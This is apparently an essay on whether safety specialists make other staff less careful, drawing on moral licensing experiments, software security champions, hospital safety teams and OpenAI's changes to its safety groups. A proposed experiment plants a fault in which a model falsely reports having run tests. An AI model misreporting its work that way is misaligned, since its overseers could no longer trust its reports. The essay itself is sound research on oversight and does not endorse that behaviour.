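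Some workers read that their employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes. These messages led 24% more workers to shirk. The workers seem to have done less of the job, but in an earlier version of the paper, which Chicago Booth summarised, the quality of the transcriptions did not clearly change.

The wording of the message seems to matter a great deal. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) reports that in an earlier draft, from 2017, cheating rose most, by 30%, when the employer said it was donating on behalf of the workers. Only that wording had a statistically significant effect. There was no clear change when the employer simply said that it would donate.

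A lab that just has a safety team is more like the employer that donates. But leaders sometimes tell capability researchers that revenue from their models funds the lab's safety work, which gives the researchers a share of the credit. If List and Momeni's result holds at AI labs, that message is more likely than the team itself to make researchers care less about safety.

List and Momeni also ran an experiment in which they cut wages to spend more on good works. Cheating rose by 25% when they redirected 5% of the wage, and by 53% when they redirected 29%. This is poor evidence of licensing, because lower pay is a reason to cheat wherever the money goes.

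Organisations may also respond less to warnings once they have a department for the problem. Kaiser and colleagues (2013) found in *Presumed Fair* that the mere presence of diversity structures, such as a policy or a training programme, led people to take claims of discrimination less seriously. People seem to have inferred that a company with such structures must be fair, which differs slightly from licensing. An engineer might similarly infer that a lab with a safety team must be safe. A manager who thinks this way could dismiss an engineer's odd test result on the grounds that the safety team would have caught anything serious.

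Such structures can still work, as the diversity committees and staff in Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's study did. A safety team could likewise prevent many failures while making everyone else's warnings easier to dismiss.

### When a good example raises standards

Other experiments with hired workers suggest the opposite. In *The Hidden Benefits of CSR*, Grieder, Kistler and Schmitz (2023) based their experiment on List and Momeni's. They paid online workers to look up phone numbers, and told some of them that the employer was giving 10% or 40% of its wage bill to the World Wildlife Fund. They then gave every worker an extra dollar and invited them to donate some of it to the same charity.

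Workers who knew of the employer's gift donated an average of 26 cents, compared with 21 cents among those who didn't. They were also more likely to give anything at all (46.4% compared with 38.5%). In a second experiment, workers were just as generous to a charity that the employer did not support, so they weren't simply trusting its choice of charity. Grieder and colleagues think the employer's gift set a standard for giving in general. But the workers heard about the gift only after finishing the job, so the experiments can't show whether it would have changed how carefully they worked.

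Burbano and Chiles did measure conduct on the job, and found that an employer's social responsibility reduced cheating, whereas List and Momeni had found an increase. They hired Mechanical Turk workers to leave five voicemails each for market research, without revealing that they owned the phone numbers and could see who had called. Workers who had read about the employer's social responsibility misreported 0.65 fewer calls on average than those who hadn't. Asking workers to sign an honour code had a similar effect (0.54 fewer), but neither measure stopped people from falsely claiming bonuses.

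Burbano and Chiles also asked about 200 full-time employees to imagine doing a similar job. Those who read that the employer was socially responsible said they would feel worse about lying to it, provided they believed it was really doing good. Among the workers who made the calls, those who said they volunteered for charities misreported more, which was the one sign of licensing. Perhaps people license themselves with their own good deeds but not with their employer's, though people who choose to volunteer may also differ in other ways.

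This would fit List and Momeni's result, since the message that clearly increased cheating was the one that gave workers a share of the credit. It would also mean that builders are less likely to feel licensed to care less about safety because a safety team exists than because they have contributed to its work. A researcher who has just spent a month on loan to the team might therefore need closer watching than one who has never met its members.

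Monitoring people may cancel the benefit of setting them a good example. Later research by Burbano and Chiles, as summarised by Columbia Business School, found that telling remote workers about the company's values helped keep them on task. Surveillance also worked, but it cancelled the benefit of talking about values. Builders may therefore take less inspiration from a safety team they see mainly as inspectors, although the inspections could still catch faults.

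A good cause can also change who applies for a job. In an experiment described by Chicago Booth, Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a data-collection company and hired 170 part-time workers. Applicants were 26% more likely to pursue the job when they learned that the work would help underprivileged children. Those who took the job after learning this also worked faster and for longer hours. A prominent safety team could similarly attract capability researchers who care about safety, partly replacing the safety-minded ones who leave to join it.

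Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, concluded that people tend to keep behaving well when they connect their past good conduct with their values, and to relax when they dwell on what they have accomplished. On this theory, a lab should explain why it has a safety team and boast less about the team's size or budget. This is easy to try, but a lab shouldn't expect much from it, because few licensing effects have replicated.

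### A test with engineers

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether a safety team licenses AI researchers to take less care. The closest experiments involve people doing small online jobs for an employer they will never meet, while a capability researcher may spend years at a lab, know members of its safety team and care about the lab's reputation.

An experiment would have to separate licensing from diffusion, because a safety team is both a good deed by the lab and a group of people who might do the checking. Researchers could hire machine-learning engineers for a day to improve a small model with a planted fault, such as a tendency to produce false reports of having run tests. They would assign the engineers at random to four groups.

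| What the engineer hears | Company's good deed | Somebody else may check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safety staff or later checks | No | No |
| The company has a large safety team, which won't see this project | Yes | No |
| The customer's own testers will check this model | No | Yes |
| The company's safety team will check this model | Yes | Yes |

The researchers would record how many outputs each engineer read, whether they reported the fault, and whether they claimed to have read more than they did. If engineers who know that the safety team won't see their project still read less than those who are told nothing, licensing would be a likely explanation, because they can't be relying on the team to check. If only the engineers who expect a later check read less, the problem is diffusion.

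The engineers might also read less because they assume a company with a safety team builds safer models. To test this, the researchers could ask each engineer how likely they thought a fault was. They could also have a colleague sit beside half the engineers in each group, to see whether licensing appears mainly when somebody is watching.

The experiment would need about 165 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as Blanken and colleagues' average of 0.31. For an effect of 0.18, the higher of Kuper and Bott's estimates, it would need about 485 in each group, or nearly 2,000 in all. Few labs have that many capability researchers to spare, so most of the engineers would have to be contractors, who have less reason to feel that a company's good deeds are partly their own.

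## Security champions and test departments in software firms

Software companies are a closer comparison with AI labs than people doing small jobs online, because they have long employed a few security specialists alongside many developers. Like capability researchers, developers mainly build things, often to a deadline. Security flaws also stay hidden until somebody looks for them, and the harm may come long after the developer has moved on.

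Many developers don't think to look for security problems until somebody reminds them. *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, a survey published in 2022, asked developers what they focus on when they review each other's code. Only nine mentioned security, although 105 worked on software where it mattered. Once the survey mentioned security, 111 said they always considered it. Some of them had probably forgotten to list a habit they had, but questionnaires whose subject is obvious are likely to overstate how careful people are.

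Software developers can consult long lists of known security flaws and run tools that search for them, while AI researchers still disagree about how to test for some of the faults they fear. An AI lab may therefore find it harder to make safety a routine task for non-specialists.

### How a champions programme works

Companies that can't put a security specialist in every team often appoint security champions, developers who also act as their team's security contact. *Security champions*, a short guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes this as a duty for an existing team member rather than a separate job.

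The UK Health Security Agency's *Security champions* sets out typical rules. Every software team must nominate at least one champion and give them time and training. Champions should help with threat modelling (working out how an attacker could misuse a system) and take part in design reviews and incident response. They needn't be experts, because they can call on the agency's security staff.

Amazon Web Services' *Build a Security Champions Program* recommends choosing security champions who are enthusiastic and like to teach. It also asks for honest people who will report a flaw with enough information for somebody to decide whether to accept the risk or stop the release. Such a champion notices problems and passes them on, but doesn't necessarily have the authority to stop a release.

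Champions usually keep most of their ordinary work. Secure Code Warrior, which sells security training, reports that the software company Sage had more than 200 champions. It gives 3.5 hours a week, or 10% of working time, as an example of the time each might spend building skills. At that rate, 200 champions would together spend 700 hours a week, as much as 20 full-time specialists, though much of that time would go to learning rather than checking code.

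Some champions volunteer and others are assigned the role. Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues surveyed 73 champions at Visma, a large Norwegian software company, and interviewed 11 people for *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (2023). They found that volunteers and assigned champions differed notably in motivation and tasks. A company that relies on volunteers may get keener champions, but its most careless teams may be the least likely to have a volunteer.

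There is much more advice about these programmes than evidence that they work. *Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams* (2023), a literature review by Aalvik, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, found only 11 studies to include and drew from them 14 steps and 32 actions for setting up a programme.

### Champions without support

One of the few studies to follow a programme inside a company had discouraging results. In *Security Champions Without Support*, Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023) studied a large e-commerce company that appointed champions in five development teams. They assessed each team's security practices with the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), a checklist from the security nonprofit OWASP, and held 15 interviews with champions and other developers.

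The teams differed widely in how many secure practices they adopted, and the champions differed in knowledge and commitment. But the champions agreed that neither the company's security experts nor its managers gave them enough support. Sasse and colleagues concluded that a company that appoints champions also has to give them resources and commit the whole organisation to security.

All five teams had champions, so the study can't show how the teams would have done without them, but it does show that appointing a champion doesn't reliably bring a team up to a common standard. An AI lab that judged a similar scheme by the number of champions appointed could easily miss such differences between teams.

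OWASP's *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs* describes failures at three unnamed companies. One gave people the title of security champion but no training, time or budget, mainly to show progress to outsiders. Another offered some training and certificates, but its developers were already overworked and gradually stopped taking part. At the third, the programme depended on a few enthusiasts and stalled when they left.

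The fourth company's programme lasted. It chose champions for their interest in security, trained beginners and advanced staff separately, and counted results such as threat models written and vulnerabilities found. It also had a standard way of working that stayed in place when individual champions left. These are brief anecdotes, and it's easy to identify reasons for success once a programme has succeeded.

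Too much training can drive champions away. In OWASP's *Security Champions Guide*, an organiser describes giving champions a lecture at each meeting and homework for the following week. After a few weeks, many stopped coming and said there was too much to learn. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, warns in *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* that champions also lose interest when their duties are vague and keep growing. It suggests agreeing on a narrow role and a fixed amount of time at the start.

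Privacy champions, who look after the handling of personal data, have had similar problems. Tahaei and colleagues interviewed 12 of them in North America, Europe and Asia for a 2021 study listed in *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022). *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law* (2026) reports that many of these champions struggled with colleagues' negative attitudes to privacy, competing priorities and a shortage of tools. They kept attention on privacy through informal conversations and with managers' support.

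Privacy champions may also leave companies that treat privacy poorly, according to *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers* (2022). Those companies would then have trouble keeping champions, even though they need them most.

### What the BSIMM survey can show

Supporters of champions often cite the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a survey of companies' security programmes that began in 2008. Assessors record which of 128 activities each company carries out, as *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) explains. In the survey's 14th edition, companies with a champions programme scored 25% higher on average than those without one, according to Synopsys' *BSIMM Trends and Recommendations*.

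The following edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM15*, covered 121 companies. Of the top-scoring fifth, 92% (about 22 of 24 companies) had security champions, according to Information Security Buzz.

However, the score counts a company's security activities and doesn't measure how secure its software is. A champions programme is one of those activities, so a company that starts one gains a point even if its champions never find a flaw. Companies with higher scores also tend to have older security programmes, and a company with a large security budget can afford both champions and many of the other activities. The champions may therefore have had little to do with the rest of the score.

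The survey's publishers also sell security products and services. Companies choose whether to take part, and those that neglect security have little reason to invite an assessor. The newest edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report*, covers 111 organisations. It is useful for seeing what committed companies do, but it is poor evidence that champions make developers more careful. Counting the serious flaws each company found after release would be more informative, though companies that look harder would also find more.

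### When developers leave security to the testers

Interviews with developers give a better idea of how specialists affect everyone else. For *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle*, Assal and Chiasson (2018) interviewed 13 developers about 15 teams at different North American companies. They divided the work into six stages, from design to testing after development, and judged how much attention each team paid to security at each stage. Six teams considered security at most stages, while the other nine gave it little or no attention.

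The less attentive teams commonly made one person or group solely responsible for security. A developer on one such team was sure that security testing mattered but left it to the testers, who knew more about it, saying "that's someone else's to do". Critics of safety teams expect something similar from capability researchers.

But the more attentive teams also had specialists. All six relied on independent testers, and some also had separate security reviewers. The table compares five of the 15 teams, using Assal and Chiasson's team numbers.

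| Team | Who checks security | What developers do about it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Independent reviewers and testers | Study possible threats during design, and fix or answer every objection |
| 2 | A testing team | Leave security testing to that team |
| 4 | One developer with security expertise | Flag sensitive features for the expert, but don't test their own code for security |
| 7 | One operations engineer, when he has time | Give it low priority, because nobody blames them for security flaws |
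| 10 | Nobody after development | Sometimes approve each other's code without much thought when busy |

Developers on Team 5 could argue with the testers but needed a good reason to dismiss an objection. On Team 1, another of the attentive teams, a developer whose code had a security flaw at the final test would be "in trouble" and have to fix it quickly. Developers on Team 7 had to answer for ordinary bugs but not for security flaws. These accounts suggest that specialists do less harm to ownership when developers still have to answer for what the specialists find.

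Developers don't necessarily take over security when there are no specialists, as Team 10 shows. Its developer knew about tools that scan code for flaws, but didn't use them because nobody required it and his colleagues were unlikely to bother. He had previously worked on Team 11, one of the six that took security seriously, so his own attitude can't explain the difference between the two teams.

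Specialists can also make developers more alert. At one company, a new tester found a serious flaw by trying to break the product, and the developers then began checking for similar problems themselves. In a later survey by Assal and Chiasson, 79% of the 43 developers whose software had had a security problem said the problem had made them more concerned about security in the long term. A safety team could have the same effect if it shows builders the faults in their models rather than just fixing them quietly.

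The interviews covered only 13 developers, so they can't show how common any of this is. Each developer was also the only source on their team, and may have blamed colleagues or managers for their own neglect.

In *Software security in practice*, Assal, Morkonda and colleagues (2025) analysed the same interviews more fully to study motivation. They found that even developers who cared about security could become passive if they believed it "is handled elsewhere". In teams that treated security as a shared duty, seeing colleagues spend time on it encouraged others to join in. Because these findings come from the same interviews, they don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

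One developer's story in the new analysis shows why developers need to stay involved. A tester had written a test in which an ordinary program tried to reach the kernel, the protected core of an operating system. When the program got in, the tester thought everything was fine, but the developer realised that the test had uncovered a security flaw. Assal and colleagues suggest that testers and developers learn from each other when they work more closely together.

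### Most developers say it is their job

*Think secure from the beginning* (Assal and Chiasson, 2019) reports a larger survey, of 123 developers in Canada and the United States. Most disagreed with statements that security was somebody else's responsibility, whereas earlier research, including a 2011 study by Xie and colleagues, had found that developers tended to see it that way.

Assal and Chiasson gave developers a list of 29 possible reasons for putting off security work. The most common was having no formal plan or process, followed by not knowing about tools that could analyse code. The belief that somebody else was handling security came tenth. Developers at smaller companies were more likely to say that they had no plan or that other work came first.

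This suggests that many developers would do more if their company told them what to do and gave them the means. A central team could help by writing the plan and supplying the tools. The developers already relied on such help, and most said they could ask more experienced colleagues for advice.

The survey may make developers look more responsible than they are, because it explained software security to them before asking most of its questions about it, and few people like to admit that they ignore a known danger. But even developers who exaggerated their sense of duty had little reason to say there was no plan if there was one. Assal and Chiasson also didn't compare developers who had a security team with those who didn't.

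### The new person everyone hands it to

Many practitioners recommend security champions as a way to spread ownership of security. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), which draws on practitioners' webinars, reports that development teams were unwilling to own security and unsure who did. The proposed remedies included champions and teams that mix developers with security staff. But the rest of a team could also leave security to its champion.

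Something like this had already happened on two of the teams Assal and Chiasson studied, although neither team called its experts champions. On Team 4, the other developers decided which features were sensitive, so the expert might never see a flaw in a feature they thought was harmless. On Team 12, developers with security knowledge became "overloaded" because they had to review other people's code on top of their own work.

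A small drop in other people's effort could cancel the time a champion adds. The median team in the 2019 survey had eight members and spent 10% of its effort on security, which is 28 hours a week if everyone works 35 hours. If one member becomes a champion and adds 3.5 hours a week, but the other seven each cut back by half an hour, the total is still 28 hours. The team might still be better off, because a trained champion may find more security problems in an hour than an untrained colleague, but it would also depend more on one person.

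Some companies try to prevent this by saying plainly who is responsible. *Security Champion*, a guide for staff at the Norwegian software consultancy Bouvet, states that the whole team is responsible for security. It also calls the champion "the team's security conscience", which might give the others an excuse to leave security to the champion.

A clear statement is unlikely to be enough, since a similar instruction to teams of AI agents didn't reliably help in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments. A champion resembles the safety lead in those experiments, except that the lead could change any file, while champions often have to persuade a colleague or manager to make the change.

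None of these studies measured what the other developers did before and after their team got a champion. The OWASP programme stalled when its champions left, which suggests that their colleagues hadn't taken over much of the work. A company could check for the same problem when a champion goes on holiday. If the other developers keep finding and fixing security flaws at the usual rate, the champion probably hasn't become the only person looking for them.

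### Making security part of everyone's job

A company can also try to change how all its developers work without placing a specialist in each team. For his doctoral research, Weir (2020) designed workshops for software teams and found that they could improve a team's security work at a reasonable cost and without help from security professionals. Some developers can evidently do more of the security work themselves, although they needed someone to organise the workshops and an employer willing to give them the time.

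Microsoft has a large security staff, but in 2024 it also made security part of every employee's performance review. This kind of review could help on teams like Team 7. It gives other employees a stronger reason to look for flaws, and the firm keeps the specialists who can help them.

The 2019 survey gives some reason to doubt that pay and promotion would make developers care much more about security. Of 21 possible reasons for caring about security, developers ranked financial reward last and the belief that security was a shared responsibility third. But people often play down how much money matters to them, and perhaps few of these developers had worked anywhere that rewarded security.

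Microsoft applied the rule to all its employees, so it has no comparison group among its own staff. The rule could also lead to box-ticking, as in banks, because a manager can easily see that an employee has finished a training course, but not that the employee read a colleague's code carefully and found nothing wrong.

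## Patient safety officers and specialist teams in hospitals

Doctors and nurses already expect to answer for their patients' safety, so hospitals are a good place to see whether specialists weaken that sense of duty. Hospitals also count infections, cardiac arrests and deaths, so researchers can check whether patients came to less harm after specialists arrived. Researchers have much less often measured how specialists affected other staff.

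### The NHS's patient safety specialists

A patient safety officer is a hospital employee who leads work on preventing harm to patients. The officer may organise investigations after something goes wrong, make sure wards act on national safety warnings, and pass on expertise to colleagues. In 2020, England's National Health Service (NHS) asked each of its organisations to appoint at least one senior officer of this kind. NHS England's *Identifying patient safety specialists* (2020) describes them as "captains of the team" who are expected to work full time on patient safety.

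For *Professionalising patient safety?* (2024), Martin, Pralat and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had helped design or introduce the role. One recalled that national warnings used to reach somebody very junior, who might swap an old chemical for a new one and think the job was done. The designers hoped a senior expert would understand the wider problem and have enough influence to get it fixed.

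They also did not want to load everything onto one person, and said that responsibility for safety had to stay spread across the organisation. Q community's *A new national patient safety strategy for the NHS*, which announced the plan to health workers, stated that "accountability remains with the board." In an online discussion called *Patient safety specialists*, one commenter still worried that "everything could get pushed to that person".

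Many specialists had too little time for that to happen. Martin and colleagues also surveyed 184 of the roughly 800 specialists in England. Of those who gave their hours, 38% had no protected time for the role, and only 16% had the equivalent of at least four days a week. Some employers had simply added the title to an existing job. One specialist was "constantly pulled to plug gaps in other areas". Fewer than a quarter of specialists took part, so the true figures could be quite different.

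The specialists also spent less time than they wanted on changing how colleagues thought about safety. In the first survey, 54% ranked the move to a "just culture", in which staff can admit mistakes without unfair blame, among their three most important tasks, but only 26% ranked it among the three that took the most time. When THIS Institute, the Cambridge research centre that ran the survey, repeated it in 2025, 42% put safety culture among their most time-consuming tasks. However, the wording had changed slightly, and different people may have answered.

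None of this shows whether doctors and nurses took less responsibility once their hospital had a specialist. In the surveys, specialists answered questions about their own work, and most thought they could make a positive difference. THIS Institute's *The patient safety specialist role* describes interviews with 26 specialists and colleagues, but reports mainly on the specialists' time, support and relationships. According to a plan for a larger study, published by the research funder NIHR, the new roles "have yet to be subjected to sustained critical scrutiny". That study includes close observation of six NHS organisations and will finish in 2028.

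The gap also exists outside England. *What effect do safety culture interventions have on health care workers in hospital settings?*, a review of attempts to improve safety culture, notes that only a minority of the measures in use cover effects on staff, such as their safety behaviour.

There is better evidence that older specialist roles help patients. In the SENIC study of 1985, Haley and colleagues found fewer infections in American hospitals that had strong infection-control programmes with dedicated staff. Like the research on diversity staff, the study suggests that making somebody responsible helps, but it doesn't show whether everybody else became more careful.

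### Calling for a rapid response team

A rapid response team is a group of critical care staff who come to an ordinary ward when a patient suddenly gets worse. Ward staff call the team when the patient meets set criteria, such as very low blood pressure. Some people feared that ward staff would rely on the team, stop treating these patients themselves and gradually lose the skill to do so.

The main trial, *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT investigators, 2005), randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual. Over six months, it found no clear difference between the two groups in cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths or unplanned admissions to intensive care, so it did not show the benefit that supporters had hoped for. The result also makes it unlikely that the teams seriously damaged ward care in those months. However,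 good work by the teams could have hidden a smaller decline in what ward staff did, and ward staff's skills may take longer than six months to fade.

*Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes of in-hospital patients?*, a summary in the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reports that ward staff in the trial referred only a minority of the patients who met the criteria. Staff were therefore not handing over patients too readily. The summary adds that 23 hospitals may have been too few to detect a benefit.

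A later analysis of the same hospitals, *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, covered 741,744 patients. Serious adverse events were less common in hospitals where a larger share of emergency team calls came before the patient's heart stopped or the patient died. The teams seem to have depended on ward staff to notice trouble and act early, though hospitals with alert nurses probably also cared for patients better in other ways.

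According to *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate as per the early warning system (EWS) protocol?*, a review of interview studies, nurses may hesitate to call the rapid response team because they fear criticism for calling unnecessarily, and dismissive responses from the team add to that fear. Junior doctors often feel they should call the patient's own senior doctor first. *Fostering self-determination of bedside providers to promote active participation in rapid response events* describes ward staff who were relieved when help came but sometimes felt the team was criticising their care. It also cites research in which the teams improved morale and gave ward staff opportunities to learn. An engineer whose first report to a safety team gets a dismissive reply may similarly hesitate to send a second.

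Some responsibility passes to the specialists. In focus groups reported in *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System*, responding doctors often had to change the treatment of "another team's patient" and take responsibility for the change. That is reasonable in an emergency, but the ward doctor may learn little if the responder makes the decision and leaves.

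No study seems to have tested ward staff's skills before and after a hospital introduced a rapid response team. Researchers have mostly asked staff for their views. For example, Róin, Axelsen and Bunkenborg (2025), in *A Bridge Between Cultures for Better Patient Care*, held focus groups with 22 ward nurses at three Danish hospitals. Nurses can describe how they work with a team, but they may not notice that they are slowly getting worse at something they now seldom do. A hospital could check for this by giving its ward nurses the same simulated emergency every year.

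Some hospitals have tried to avoid the problem by having the patient's usual doctors and nurses respond. *Impact of a Local Low-Cost Ward-Based Response System in a Canadian Tertiary Care Hospital* cites research by Howell and colleagues that linked one such system to lower mortality, although that system also included trained physician assistants. But *Emergency critical care*, a 2024 review, reports that the best results came from mature, dedicated teams that ward staff were required to call. Requiring the call may help because nurses then can't be blamed for overreacting.

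### When a second nurse checks the medicine

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. At a children's hospital, independent observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but the second nurse rarely checked independently. Usually the first nurse shared information that could sway the second, for example by saying "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" These "primed" checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

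When nurses asked for a second check that the rules didn't require, the odds of an error were 29% lower than with a single check, and the errors that did occur were potentially less serious. A nurse who asks for help because something looks odd may get more attention from a colleague than one who needs a signature. But the observers did not assign the checks at random, and nurses who ask for extra checks may simply be more careful.

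Simulated emergencies show how a shared check can fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the nurses' double-checks caught none of the 29 errors that had already been made. In 14 cases, the nurses reviewed the incorrect step together and didn't notice the error. They may have looked without paying full attention, like the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had.

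Other research on double-checks is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found only three of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* mentions an older comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checks and 2.98 without. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

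The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a nonprofit, responded to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. As the title suggests, it thinks hospitals should keep double-checks but choose them carefully. That seems sensible, since the evidence is mostly against routine, primed checks. A safety team also does a primed check if it reads an engineer's conclusions before looking at a model's outputs, so it would do better to look at the outputs first.

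### The Michigan project

The best-known success in this field also relied on one person watching another. A central line is a tube that runs through a large vein to a point near the heart so that staff can give drugs and fluids quickly. It can also let bacteria into the blood, and the resulting infections sometimes kill. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes how intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, tried to prevent these infections.

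Experts at Johns Hopkins University chose five practices supported by good evidence: washing hands, covering the patient and staff with sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing lines the patient no longer needed. They taught these to at least one doctor and one nurse from each unit, who then taught their colleagues. The units also stocked a cart with everything a doctor needed to insert a line. A nurse watched each insertion with a checklist and stopped any doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency.

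Each hospital's infection-control specialists counted the infections and used their knowledge to help the unit's team carry out the programme. The people who cared for the patients did the work of preventing infections and regularly saw their unit's results.

The 103 units that reported data recorded 375,757 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient having a central line for one day). The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 2.3 within three months and 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero, so at least half of the units were reporting no infections. The average started much higher than the median because some units had very high rates. After adjustment for differences between hospitals, the estimated overall reduction was 66%.

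The study had no control group, because every unit wanted to take part and choose when to start. Nearly half of the units had no data from before the programme, mostly because they began it immediately. But the reduction was even larger among the 53 units that reported continuously from the beginning. Later research cited in Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues' *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013) makes it more likely that the effect was real. Deaths in hospital fell at 95 participating hospitals compared with 364 others in the region, though deaths within 30 days did not clearly differ. In a randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals that used the programme improved faster than the general trend.

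### Why the checklist worked

Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, thought popular accounts missed most of what had happened by giving most of the credit to the checklist. They argued that preventing infections is especially prone to diffusion of responsibility, because one careless person can undo everybody else's care and it's often hard to tell who that was. Having a nurse record each step meant that a doctor's lapse was no longer anonymous, and removing anonymity is a known remedy for social loafing.

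The nurses needed support to do this. Some feared that doctors would react angrily, and some doctors thought being challenged would make them look stupid in front of colleagues. The programme's leaders encouraged senior doctors to ask nurses to challenge them. They also told nurses to phone them if a doctor refused to stop. A few doctors phoned to complain that the programme was "fomenting revolution among nurses". No nurse ever phoned, but some threatened to, and this was very effective.

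The leaders required units to follow the main principles but let them write their own checklists, which probably made staff feel that the programme belonged to them. Each unit could compare its infection rate with the group's, and many posted their results on notice boards or kept a count of weeks without an infection. If a unit failed to send in its data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive and, if that didn't work, asked the unit to leave, though no unit left.

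This explanation is plausible, but two of its five authors had led the programme and so had a stake in the explanation. The other three worked from documents, social theory and interviews with those two, because nobody had studied the wards while the programme was running. The explanation can't show how much each part contributed.

### England's repeat

England tried to reproduce Michigan's results between 2009 and 2011 in a programme called Matching Michigan, which involved more than 200 units. By the end, adult units averaged 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as Michigan. But the units joined in four groups, and those still waiting improved as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same rate. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, called the result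 surprising and suggested that infections had been falling anyway.

While the programme was running, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were taking part. They found that the programme differed from the original in several ways.

| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Who led it | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
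| Contact between units | Frequent calls and a workshop every six months | Two training events, then poorly attended online sessions |
| Who reported infections | Infection-control staff from outside the unit | Whoever the unit chose |
| The recommended practices | New to the units as a checklist | Mostly national policy since 2007 |
| Average infections per 1,000 catheter-days at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 in the first group |

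Staff credited the programme with transforming care at only one of the 17 units. At five it strengthened work already under way, and at 11 it made little difference. Many staff saw it as another order from the government and couldn't tell what was new about it. At one unit, someone crossed out the programme's name, "Matching Michigan", on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

England's result is therefore weak evidence against the Michigan approach. After years of national campaigns, most English units already followed the recommended practices at least most of the time, so they had less to improve. Staff who ignored the programme could still take infections seriously, and some of them resented it partly because they were proud of their earlier work. Hospitals that missed the campaigns' targets had faced severe consequences. The campaigns may have reduced infections without making staff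 feel much ownership of safety, although the study did not measure this.

Most English units also didn't use the checklist in the way that made individual lapses visible. Only eight of the 17 understood that somebody should use it while the doctor inserted the line, and only two consistently did so. Others treated it as a form to complete afterwards.

### What the transformed unit did

Staff at the unit that changed most had tried to reduce infections before, without much success. When they began collecting data for the programme, they were shocked by how high their infection rate was. A young consultant (a senior doctor) brought doctors and nurses together to lower it, and it eventually fell to zero. Staff described the programme as the first of its kind that belonged to the unit and had not come from outside.

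The data mattered because the staff believed it. At some of the other units, doctors dismissed high infection rates as bad data, and nothing changed. At others, hospital executives cared only that the figures arrived on time. A nurse at one of these said that staff had gone "back to just tick boxing" and completely lost interest in how doctors inserted lines. Builders could likewise act on a safety team's figures about their own models' faults or disregard them, depending on whether they trust the figures and help collect them.

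The consultant also gave nurses the power to stop a procedure, which an AI lab could copy for training runs. At first, a senior nurse watched each procedure, because senior nurses would be more confident about interrupting. Nurses watched the consultants as well as the junior doctors, and everybody could see that the same rules applied to both. As in Michigan, ordinary ward staff held the power to stop a procedure. If only visiting specialists could have stopped a doctor, nurses would have had less reason to watch closely.

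The evidence is weakest on whether specialists need to teach as well as inspect. Michigan's experts did both, training the units' own leaders and following up with units that failed to report. England's training was shorter, and arguments over how to define an infection took up much of it. Teaching probably helped Michigan's staff take over the work, but Pronovost and colleagues did not test any part of the programme separately. Most of the Michigan units also had more room to improve than England's.

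Formal rules had little effect in units where senior doctors ignored them. One junior doctor told Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues about a consultant who insisted on inserting central lines with just a pair of gloves. The junior doctor knew this was wrong but complied because refusing would have made "the rest of your day miserable".

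## What happened when AI labs formed, split and merged safety teams

Since 2023, OpenAI has closed or reorganised four groups of safety specialists, and the company and the Financial Times disagree over whether it closed a fifth. It is hard to tell from these changes how a safety team affects other researchers, because the groups had very different jobs and OpenAI was changing its models, managers and business plans at the same time.

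### OpenAI's safety groups, 2023 to 2026

| Group | Main job | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people | Announced it in 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on preparing the company and society for AI with general, human-level abilities | Closed it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission of benefiting all of humanity | Formed it in September 2024 and closed it by February 2026 |
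| Safety Systems | Making models behave safely and testing for dangerous abilities | Put it under an executive who also runs research in July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Disbanded it in July 2026, according to the Financial Times, or kept it, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI's Superalignment team closed after both its leaders left, and one of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly about the company's priorities. Five months later Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that OpenAI spread Brundage's staff across other teams and moved the economists among them under its new chief economist.

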